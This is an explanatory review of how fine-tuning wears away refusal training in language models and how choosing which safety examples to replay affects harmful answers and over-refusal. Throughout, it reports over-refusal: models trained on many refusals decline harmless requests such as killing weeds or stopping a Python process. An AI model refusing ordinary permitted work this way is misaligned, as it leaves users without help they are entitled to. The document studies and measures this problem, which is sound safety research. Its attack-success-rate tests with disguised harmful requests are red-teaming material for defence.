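# Choosing Which Safety Examples to Replay During Continued Fine-Tuning

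## How fine-tuning wears away safety training and what replay does about it

A large language model usually goes through two broad stages of training before the public can use it. Pre-training on huge amounts of text teaches it to predict what comes next. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones, such as a request for working malware. Many organisations then continue the training on their own examples to make the model better at one job, as a hospital or a tutoring company might. This further training, called fine-tuning, often makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

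A common remedy is replay, which means mixing some safety examples into the examples of the new task (the task data). Most of these safety examples are refusal examples, which pair a harmful request with an answer that declines it. Replay helps, but safety examples take work to write and check, they add to the training time, and too many of them cause over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests. Developers therefore have a reason to add only a few, and then it may matter a good deal which ones they choose. Researchers have tried many rules for choosing, from sorting examples by type of harm to estimating how each one changes the model's weights. Any such rule has to work better than picking examples at random, which takes no extra work.

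### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a list of inputs, each with the answer that the developer would like. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along the desired answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and training tries to raise it. For *m* examples, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

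$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them. The system prompt $s_i$ contains the developer's standing instructions, $u_i$ is the user's message and $a_i$ is the desired answer. Each term of the sum is the loss on one example, which is about 0.7 for an answer with probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01.

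The gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would raise the loss fastest. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient on the next batch of examples, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and one full pass through the data is an epoch.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries. At rank 4, meaning that *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, *B* and *A* together have only 32,768.

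The sum above includes no refusals unless the task data contain some. If the data consist of recipes and maths problems, a step that lowers the loss on recipes may also make refusals less likely, and the training objective doesn't measure that change. Nothing in the objective protects refusals, though this alone doesn't show that they will wear away.

Qi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning wears away safety training in two models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both for one epoch on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, after removing 1,902 examples that touched on safety, which left about 50,000. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%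 for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, the shares rose somewhat less, to 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The training settings made a large difference. A higher learning rate and smaller batches took Llama to 46.4% on the same Alpaca data. More epochs did not make things worse, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. LoRA gave no protection: Llama ended at 25.2% with it, against 16.1% when all the weights could change. (The LoRA run also used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so it would be wrong to conclude that LoRA itself does more damage.)

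It is less clear why fine-tuning weakens safety training. Qi and colleagues suggest either catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities while learning new ones, or a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two. They did find that the damage was uneven, with safety consistently weaker for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, across both models and all the harmless datasets. This is perhaps the simplest argument for choosing safety examples carefully, since examples from the badly damaged categories might help more than examples from categories that hold up without replay.

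The erosion also appears in somewhat newer models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row (code, summaries of German text, science questions) and tried all six orders. The share of harmful answers rose in every run, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the task order. Both are small open models, and it is unknown how far these figures apply to the largest commercial systems.

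### Adding safety examples back

Replay is an old idea in machine learning. It means training again on some of the earlier data while learning something new. Each replayed refusal example adds a term to the sum in the formula. If training on the task makes that refusal less probable, its loss goes up, and the next gradient step partly restores its probability.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for experiments on language models. The researchers randomly selected questions from a public collection of harmful questions that hired workers had asked an Anthropic chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each question as an instruction, turning "How do I break into a house?", for example, into a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote a safe answer for each, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

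Their paper reports 2,000 questions, but the dataset that later researchers use has 2,483 pairs, according to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025). This dataset has become a standard candidate pool, the larger collection from which researchers choose a smaller set.

Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B for four epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that they checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples lowered harm scores, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to lower them substantially. Most of these scores appear only in charts, but Pham and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on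 Llama 2 7B. With safety examples chosen at random from the same pool, the mean harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 2.37 with none to 0.57 with 1,000.

Adding safety examples hardly changed general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. But the model became overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues also tried 50 harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, such as one about killing weeds, and the model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. They suspect that the training data lacked harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Over-refusal kept rising with the number of safety examples, while most of the safety gain came from the first 1,000. So limiting the number makes sense even for a developer who has plenty of safety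 examples.

Another early result suggested that the kind of safety example matters as well as the amount. The model complied with harmful instructions more often when it trained on safety examples in their original wording as questions than when it trained on examples rewritten as instructions on the same topics.

None of this was strictly replay, though, because the first LLaMA models had no safety training to lose. As Qi and colleagues point out, the added examples were teaching refusal from scratch. They therefore tried the same kind of mixture on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did have safety training. Before fine-tuning, 5.5% of its answers got the worst grade, and after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, 31.8% did. Adding safety examples to the mixture lowered this to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, so replay recovered less than half of the loss. There is no sign that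 doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 helped, though the small rise amounts to about eight answers out of 330 and probably means nothing.

Lyu and colleagues instead mixed in the whole pool of safety examples while fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on school maths problems. On DirectHarm4, a set of 400 blunt harmful requests, maths training alone raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 2.75% to 11.00%, while adding the pool brought it down to 0.25%. They also wrote 100 trickier requests that begin like a maths problem and end with something harmful. On these, maths training alone raised the share from 4% to 22%, and adding the pool brought it down only to 14%. The refusals in the pool answer short, direct requests, and the protection seems strongest for requests of that sort. Choosing examples more carefully can't add kinds of examples that the pool lacks.

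### Measuring harm and over-refusal

The percentages so far are attack success rates or similar measures. The attack success rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful test requests, so lower is safer. The word "attack" is a little misleading, because many of the requests are asked plainly. A harmfulness score is a grader's rating averaged over all the answers. Two models can have the same harmfulness score but different attack success rates if one refuses nearly everything but occasionally complies fully, while the other gives mildly bad answers throughout.

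Hardly anyone grades thousands of answers by hand, so the grader is normally another program. The choice varies from one team to the next:

| Study | Harmful test requests | Grader | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Several sets of 40 to 178 | A small language model trained on human ratings | Mean score, 0 to 4 |
| Qi and colleagues | 330 in 11 categories | GPT-4 with the usage policy and a rubric | Mean score, 1 to 5, and share of answers scoring 5 |
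| Lyu and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench, 400 from DirectHarm4 | GPT-4 | Share of answers scoring 5 |
| Pham and colleagues | 700 from BeaverTails; disguised requests from SALAD-Bench | The grader of Bianchi and colleagues; a classifier called MD-Judge | Mean score, 0 to 4; share of unsafe answers |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 240 from HarmBench | A classifier built on Llama 2 13B | Share of harmful answers |

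The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the grader. Qi and colleagues ran five graders over the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic language, flagged 0.3% of the answers. Two similar tools, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, flagged 0.6% and 1.8%. GPT-4 gave its worst grade to 31.8%. A search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", which counts any answer without one as harmful, flagged 44.6%.

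The tools measure different things. A toxicity detector can miss working malware because the code may contain no toxic language. The phrase search mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones and harmful responses for refusals. When asked for a forum post that would lure gamblers into bigger bets, the model wrote one in favour of responsible gambling, but the search counted it as harmful because it contained no apology. The search also counted instructions for attacking a website as a refusal because a disclaimer at the end used the word "illegal".

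GPT-4 came closer to human judgement. Four of the researchers graded 400 answers themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance (where 1 is perfect), was 0.79 on whether an answer was harmful but only 0.54 on its exact grade from 1 to 5.

The choice of test requests matters just as much. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the same fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.00% on DirectHarm4, with GPT-4 grading both. DirectHarm4 deliberately draws its requests from four categories that fine-tuned models tend to handle poorly.

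The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that a model declines, varies with the test set. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B refuses 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a common set with questions like "How can I kill a Python process?", and 72.4% of those in OR-Bench-hard, a more difficult set. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, fine-tuning without replay lowered the OR-Bench-hard rate to 12.3% on average, so it seems to wear away refusal in general, including unwanted refusals of harmless requests.

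A model with a rate of 10% in one study may therefore be more or less safe than a model with a rate of 20% in another. Readers can still compare two sets of safety examples within one study, where the model, task, test requests and grader stay the same.

### The selection problem

Write *D* for the task data, *P* for the candidate pool and *k* for the budget, the number of safety examples that a developer is prepared to add. (Some studies state the budget as a share of the training data instead.) The task is to pick from *P* a replay set *S* of at most *k* examples. Let $\theta_S$ be the model that results from fine-tuning on *D* and *S* together. The problem is then

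$$\min_{S\subseteq P,\ |S|\le k} H(\theta_S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad O(\theta_S)\le o_{\max},\quad A(\theta_S)\ge a_{\min}$$

where *H* is the rate of harmful answers, *O* the over-refusal rate and *A* the accuracy on the new task. The two limits, $o_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$, are for the developer to set. Without them the problem has a silly solution, a model that refuses everything.

Trying every possible set is infeasible because there are about $10^{180}$ ways to choose 100 examples from 2,483, and finding *H* for each set takes a complete fine-tuning run followed by grading. Testing the examples one at a time would need only 2,483 runs, but it would show little about how they work together. For example, two nearly identical refusals may each do very well alone, but using both may be no better than using one.

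Results also vary by chance from run to run. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated a sequence on Llama with three random seeds, the final attack success rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Variation that large could easily hide the effect of a single refusal among thousands of training examples.

Every method of targeted selection (choosing by a rule or score instead of at random) therefore replaces *H* with something easier to obtain, such as a label for the type of harm, a measure of similarity to the task data, or a gradient computed before training begins. Each relies on a guess that examples with good scores will also prevent harmful answers after fine-tuning, and only an actual training run can test that guess. A fair comparison uses several random sets of the same size, since any one set may do well by luck. A larger random set is a harder test. If 100 selected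 examples do no better than 200 random ones, the scoring has gained very little, provided the extra 100 need no extra resources and cause no more over-refusal.

### Where in training the choice falls

Developers can choose data for safety at four points, which the literature doesn't always separate. Before fine-tuning, they can choose the examples for the original safety training. During fine-tuning, they can choose which safety examples to replay alongside the task data. After fine-tuning, they can repair the model with a short round of training on safety examples. They can also filter the task data, removing or down-weighting the examples that do the most damage. Pham and colleagues describe two methods of this last kind, SAFT and SEAL, and contrast them with their own approach of adding outside safety examples.

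The following sections treat these four interventions separately because a result for one need not hold for another. In original safety training, the model has yet to learn refusal, so broad coverage of harms may matter most. The LLaMA experiments of Bianchi and colleagues belong in this category, despite their influence on replay. Replay works on a model that already refuses, and the best examples may be those whose refusals the new task would otherwise erase, which can differ between tasks. In a repair, the damage can be measured directly, but there are no task data to preserve the new skill, so a strong correction could undo some of what the model gained from fine-tuning. Filtering removes harmful task examples but adds no refusals. A score that identifies those examples may be useless for ranking safety examples, and each removal leaves the model with less data for learning the task.

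## Refusals spread across harm categories compared with random selection

An obvious way to choose a replay set is to make it cover many kinds of harm. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning damages safety more in some categories than in others, and a small random set might contain nothing about malware or fraud. Pham and colleagues tested category coverage together with the idea that the type of answer in a safety example matters as well as its topic.

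They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. For every selection rule, they drew the safety examples from the same 2,483 pairs by Bianchi and colleagues.

### Four types of safety example

That pool contains both refusals and other answers. Pham and colleagues sorted the pairs into four types using WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a request is harmful and whether the answer refuses it.

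| Type | Content | Example from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Refusal of a harmful request | A request for steps to steal from Starbucks; the answer declines and recommends legal ways to get things |
| T2 | Safe answer to a harmful request | A request to research religions with customs that others consider intolerable; the answer is a cautious overview |
| T3 | Refusal of a harmless request | A request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies; the answer only warns that robbery is a serious crime |
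| T4 | Helpful answer to a harmless request | A request to demonstrate how to cook something; the answer asks what the user would like to cook |

The sorting is rough. The question about religions isn't obviously harmful, and the answer about Kentucky looks more like a misunderstanding than a refusal. But T1, the ordinary refusal example, is clear enough.

To compare the types, the researchers added 50 random examples of a single type to the task data and repeated this over ten random draws. T1 examples gave the lowest harmfulness, while helpfulness on ordinary instructions hardly varied between types. This is roughly as expected, since an exchange about cooking adds little that Alpaca doesn't already contain. The difference in harmfulness matters for the comparison with random selection because a random draw from the pool includes all four types.

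They also drew examples from BeaverTails, a collection of about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers to about 3,000 harmful requests as refusals, for about $0.70. At every size they tried, random samples of these refusals led to lower attack success rates than random samples of pairs labeled safe. This is weaker evidence for refusals than it seems, because the two samples also differed in their requests and in who wrote the answers.

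### Three ways to cover the categories

The pool lacks the labels needed to spread examples across categories, so Pham and colleagues had a language model assign one or more harm categories to each pair, using the BeaverTails definitions. Their simplest rule, stratified sampling, draws the same number of examples at random from each category.

Prototype sampling looks for the most typical examples instead. It uses Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If category $c_j$ contains the *n* examples $d_1,\dots,d_n$, and $E(d)$ is the embedding of example *d*, the centre of the category, or centroid, is the average

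$$\mu_j=\frac{E(d_1)+E(d_2)+\dots+E(d_n)}{n}$$

The rule scores each example by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the centroid,

$$s(c_j,d)=\frac{E(d)\cdot\mu_j}{\lVert E(d)\rVert\,\lVert\mu_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The examples with the highest scores in each category make up the replay set. A category about theft would therefore supply ordinary theft requests and leave out the odd ones, so the set covers every category but may have little variety within each.

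Similarity to a labelled set avoids labelling the pool at all. For each category it takes a reference set $B_j$ of BeaverTails pairs that belong to that category and no other, and it computes a candidate's average cosine similarity to the set:

$$s(c_j,d)=\frac{1}{|B_j|}\sum_{b\in B_j}\cos\big(E(b),E(d)\big)$$

Each candidate goes to the category where its average is highest, and the rule again keeps the top scorers in each category.

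Every rule also has a refusal-only variant, which discards everything except T1 before choosing. (The paper abbreviates the rules as SSS, PSS and Cossim, and adds "-B" for the refusal-only variants.)

### Results

Without any safety examples the mean harmfulness score was 2.37 on the scale from 0 to 4. The scores with safety examples were as follows, where the ± figures are confidence intervals over repeated runs:

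| Safety examples | Random | Stratified | Stratified, refusals only | Prototype, refusals only | Similarity, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
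| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Stratified refusals had a lower mean than random examples at every size. With 100 or 150 examples, the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the advantage there is probably real. With 50 or 250, they overlap slightly, and with 350 or more, the difference is too small to mean much.

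With 100 examples, nearly all of the improvement came from keeping only refusals. Spreading the examples across harm categories lowered the score from 1.84 to 1.82, a negligible change given the variation in scores, and then keeping only refusals lowered it to 1.59. With 150 examples, the two changes contributed more equally. Spreading the examples across categories lowered the score from 1.48 to 1.32, and keeping only refusals lowered it further to 1.19. Category coverage may therefore help a little, but not reliably.

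The table also doesn't include a random set of refusals, so we can't tell how much spreading examples across harm categories helps once all of them are refusals. Random refusals might do just as well as stratified ones.

Spreading refusals across harm categories might add little because a random set already covers most categories, unless the set is tiny or some categories are very rare. A category that makes up 3% of a pool has only about a 5% chance of being absent from 100 random draws, and about a 22% chance of being absent from 50.

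Pham and colleagues also tested the same models on the disguised harmful requests of SALAD-Bench. They estimate the attack success rate without safety examples at 58%. With 150 examples, it was 27.39% ± 3.67 for random selection, 23.40% ± 1.08 for stratified sampling and 20.39% ± 2.95 for stratified refusals. With 100 examples, the rates were 38.67%, 37.06% and 31.42%, so coverage again contributed little at that size. The main test might favour the rules that use categories, because its 700 requests and the category definitions both come from BeaverTails. SALAD-Bench is a separate collection, and the results there were similar.

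The prototype and similarity rules always pick the same examples, and Pham and colleagues report a single run for each size. Scores under these rules don't improve steadily with more examples. The refusal-only similarity rule scored worse with 150 examples (1.44) than with 100 (1.39), and the refusal-only prototype rule did no better with 350 than with 250. Differences of about 0.1 between these rules and the others are not worth interpreting. With 1,000 examples, both versions of prototype sampling did slightly worse than random selection, perhaps because typical examples become repetitive, though the difference could also be noise.

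This affects the paper's headline claim that only 0.05% more training data cuts harmfulness by up to 41%. The 41% matches one score in the table, the 1.39 from a single run of the refusal-only similarity rule with 100 examples, compared with 2.37 for no safety examples. Adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%, so the abstract understates the amount of data by a factor of ten. Choosing 100 examples at random also cuts the score by 22%.

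### How many random examples a targeted set is worth

Targeted selection compares well with random selection when the sets are the same size, but a developer could instead add more random examples. Linear interpolation between the set sizes in the random column shows roughly how many random examples would match the score of a targeted set. These estimates are based on the published scores, and Pham and colleagues do not report them.

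| Stratified refusals | Random examples with the same harmfulness score | Random examples with the same SALAD-Bench attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 66 |
| 100 | 135 | 132 |
| 150 | 205 | 204 |
| 250 | 325 | 315 |

A stratified refusal is therefore about as effective as 1.3 random examples, though this estimate is quite uncertain. The confidence interval of the 150-example score corresponds to random sets of about 178 to 231 examples, and this range does not account for error in the random scores. Beyond 350 examples, the random curve is too flat for interpolation to be meaningful.

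A small stratified set beats a random set of equal size but not a much larger one. With 250 random examples, the harmfulness score was 0.95, clearly better than the 1.19 from 150 stratified refusals. At every size below 1,000, the next larger random set in the table had a lower mean score than the stratified refusals, although some of these differences are within the spread.

The steady rate suggests a simple explanation. If about a quarter of the pool taught the model little about refusing, 205 random examples would contain roughly 150 useful ones, and removing that quarter would account for the whole gain.

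How useful a rate of 1.3 is depends on what limits the number of safety examples. Training on 55 more examples alongside 20,000 takes almost no extra compute. Choosing 150 examples from a pool of 2,483 doesn't save any writing either, because the whole pool is already written. A developer who has to write new examples could still use the result to decide what to write, mainly refusals of clearly harmful requests.

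The remaining reason to use few safety examples is over-refusal. Pham and colleagues found that models refused harmless XSTest prompts more often as the number of safety examples grew. But a set of only refusals might cause more over-refusal per example than a mixed set, which would offset some of the benefit of using fewer examples. The useful comparison would be between sets that reach the same harmfulness score, such as 150 stratified refusals and 205 random examples.

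### Teaching refusal or preserving it

The paper says it studies how models forget earlier safety training, but its main model probably started without any. Meta released Llama 2 7B both as a base model with only pre-training and as a chat model with safety training. Pham and colleagues give the model's name without "chat", and the reference list of the conference paper, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), links to the base release.

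Their experiments on other models point the same way. They repeated the comparison between random selection and stratified refusals on four models, with these harmfulness scores:

| Model | Random, 50 | Stratified refusals, 50 | Random, 100 | Stratified refusals, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (base) | 2.09 ± 0.05 | 2.00 ± 0.04 | 1.80 ± 0.08 | 1.57 ± 0.08 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 1.28 ± 0.11 | 1.14 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
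| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1.47 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.07 | 1.09 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.21 ± 0.09 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

Llama 2 7B scored 2.16 with 50 random examples and 1.84 with 100. These scores are almost the same as the Llama 3 base model's and far above those of Llama 3 Instruct, which did have safety training. So the main experiment mostly measures how well a model that never learned to refuse can learn it from a small set of examples.

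The results for Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen2.5 Instruct are closer to real replay. Stratified refusals lowered their scores by 11% to 16% relative to random selection, so the advantage seems to carry over to models with safety training, though it is no larger than on the other two models. On all four models, 100 random examples worked better than 50 stratified refusals, and by the same interpolation, 50 stratified refusals were as effective as 66 to 71 random examples.

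### A retest on models with safety training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, provide the most relevant outside test. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, code and translation. To each task they added 1% safety examples, or about 70 to 100, from either BeaverTails or another public collection called Aegis. They measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as the grader. The averages over the seven tasks, in per cent, were:

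| Pool and model | No safety examples | Random | Stratified refusals | Prototype refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 20.24 | 7.50 | 6.04 | 6.81 | 4.31 |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 19.06 | 13.77 | 5.65 | 7.74 | 4.64 |
| Aegis, Mistral | 78.75 | 37.77 | 32.90 | 32.65 | 29.96 |
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 20.24 | 59.23 | 27.89 | 31.13 | 13.70 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 19.06 | 50.08 | 22.65 | 27.68 | 12.29 |
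| BeaverTails, Mistral | 78.75 | 88.31 | 71.72 | 69.43 | 62.43 |

Spreading refusals across harm categories beat random selection in all six rows, and in 37 of the 42 individual combinations of pool, model and task. This is good evidence that Pham and colleagues' rule works on models with real safety training. Within each category, picking the most typical refusals was not consistently better than picking at random.

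Random examples from BeaverTails, a safety collection, made Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 much less safe than fine-tuning with no safety examples. BeaverTails includes harmful answers as well as safe ones, and some answers in the retest plainly complied with the request. One answered a question about slipping an insect into someone's food by discussing how to get a friend to eat it. Keeping only refusals removes most of the damage, which probably explains the very large gap between random and stratified selection here. Yet even the stratified refusals left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 slightly less safe than no safety examples did, perhaps because the classifier failed to filter out some poor answers.

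A developer with a messy pool should therefore clean it before thinking about coverage of harm categories. Answer length is a poor guide to quality. When Zhang and colleagues chose the Aegis examples with the longest answers, Llama 3's average attack success rate was 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for random selection.

The retest also lacks a random set of refusals, so it can't separate the effect of coverage from that of response type either. But one of its experiments held the response constant by giving every harmful request the same one-sentence refusal. The researchers divided the harmful requests in Aegis into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. Fine-tuning with the hard examples led to lower attack success rates than fine-tuning with the easy ones on all three models. So the choice of request does matter, though the difference here came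 from whether the model already refused it, not from its harm category.

Their selection method, DataRx, turns this idea into a continuous score. It first averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, layer by layer. The refusal score *R* of any request and answer is its cosine similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful answer, averaged over all the layers. For a candidate with request $x_i$ and safe answer $y_i^{\text{safe}}$, the researchers also let the model write its own answer, $y_i^{\text{orig}}$, and compute

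$$\text{score}_i=R(x_i,y_i^{\text{safe}})-R(x_i,y_i^{\text{orig}})$$

A high score means the example contains a much clearer refusal than the model would give by itself. DataRx picks only from refusals and ignores categories, yet it had a lower average than stratified refusals in every row. On Aegis the advantage was modest, between about 1 and 3 percentage points. DataRx's inventors ran the comparison, and their paper gives two inconsistent averages for Llama 3 with BeaverTails (13.70% and 17.19%), both well below the 27.89% for stratified refusals.

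### Coverage in other kinds of safety training

Several other studies have tested coverage or diversity in safety training that isn't replay, but many researchers assume that broad coverage helps. For example, in *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made diversity across eight harm categories a design principle when they built a set of 1,000 safety examples. They also checked that their filtering didn't reduce this diversity, but neither step tests whether coverage helps.

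*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared training sets of 3,000 examples each and found that sets with varied wording made a model safer than sets deliberately built with little variety. A random sample from a broad pool is usually quite varied already, so this result is only weak evidence that varied sets would also beat random ones.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared coverage with random selection directly. They measured it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many thousands of separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics such as biological weapons. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often on harmful prompts than on Alpaca prompts. Their method builds the set one prompt at a time, each time adding

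$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

where NewCov(*x*) is the number of safety-related features that prompt *x* would newly cover and |*x*| is its length in words. Dividing by length stops the method from favouring long prompts, which activate more features.

They selected 1,200 examples in each of five ways and trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. Their six tests give these rates of unsafe answers, averaged here with equal weight:

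| Selection | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.1% |
| Lowest coverage of safety features | 13.2% |
| Clusters of similar prompts | 12.2% |
| Highest coverage, ignoring length | 10.9% |
| Highest coverage per word | 8.9% |

The coverage method performed best by a fair margin, mostly on disguised requests. Li and colleagues also cite the poor result for the lowest-coverage set as support for coverage, but this is less convincing because that set did about as well as a random one on average and better on plain harmful requests. If coverage were the main factor, minimising it should have made the results worse. The winning method also favours short prompts, and none of the five conditions chose short prompts without regard to coverage, so some of the benefit may come from prompt length.

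The researchers used a language model's labels to decide which features relate to safety. The 1,200 examples chosen by their method covered 91.7% of those features, while a random set of the same size covered 70.8%. Random selection leaves room for improvement, but it still covers a fairly broad range.

The clearest evidence against coverage comes from Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They gave four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models extra safety training with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a good answer over a bad one to the same request. They varied the number of harm topics in the training set from one to six and tested the models on topics left out of training, such as illegal weapons. More topics sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not significantly, and the number of examples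 had a stronger effect. Unlike replay, this method also shows the model a bad answer, so the result may not carry over exactly.

Models may generalise refusals across topics because they represent different kinds of harm partly through a shared signal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) distinguishes this general harm signal in a model's activations from the residual signal specific to each category. If refusal depends mainly on the general signal, replaying a refusal about theft would also strengthen refusals about weapons, and including examples of both would add little. This is only a guess about replay, because the paper's experiments changed activations directly and didn't train the model on safety examples.

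López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, give an extreme example of such generalisation. They trained Qwen3-8B on refusals about a single topic, political persuasion, using about 40,000 harmful prompts. The average rate of unsafe answers on three broad tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%. The model had learned to refuse in general, which tests of harmfulness alone would not have shown.

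## Safety examples written in the format of the new task

The refusals in most candidate pools look like chat, with a short request followed by a polite answer. Task data often look different. For example, a multiple-choice dataset may repeat the same header on every question and give each answer as a single letter. If a model learns from such data to answer anything in that format, chat-style refusals may not correct that habit.

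In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) rewrote safety examples to look like the task data. This changes how the replayed examples are worded rather than which ones are chosen, but it also tests whether a small tailored set can replace a large ordinary one.

### How the rewriting works

A second language model, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B, receives four examples from the task data and one safety example from the pool by Bianchi and colleagues. Its instructions are to turn the safety example into a new request and answer that copy the style and phrasing of the four, while keeping the content of the safe answer. The process has to start afresh for every new task. An invented example shows the idea:

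| | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task example | Choose the better way to reach the goal. Goal: dry a wet book. A. Stand it open in front of a fan. B. Seal it in a plastic bag. | A |
| Ordinary safety example | Explain how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. | I can't help with entering someone's home without permission. |
| Format-matched safety example | Choose the better way to reach the goal. Goal: get into a neighbour's house without a key. A. Try the windows. B. Wait until dark. | I can't help with entering someone's home without permission. |

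### Results with plain and altered task data

Eiras and colleagues mostly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, for one epoch, on seven datasets that included school maths, true-or-false questions and sentence completion. With each dataset in its usual format, the attack success rate on AdvBench stayed at 0% for every task, so replaying safety examples could not have lowered it.

That result probably depends on mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times higher damaged safety much more on most tasks. It also usually improved task accuracy, so a developer who meant no harm might well choose it. Mistral 7B became much less safe even at the lower rate. AdvBench is also an easy test, as Lyu and colleagues showed in experiments that found a gap between it and DirectHarm4.

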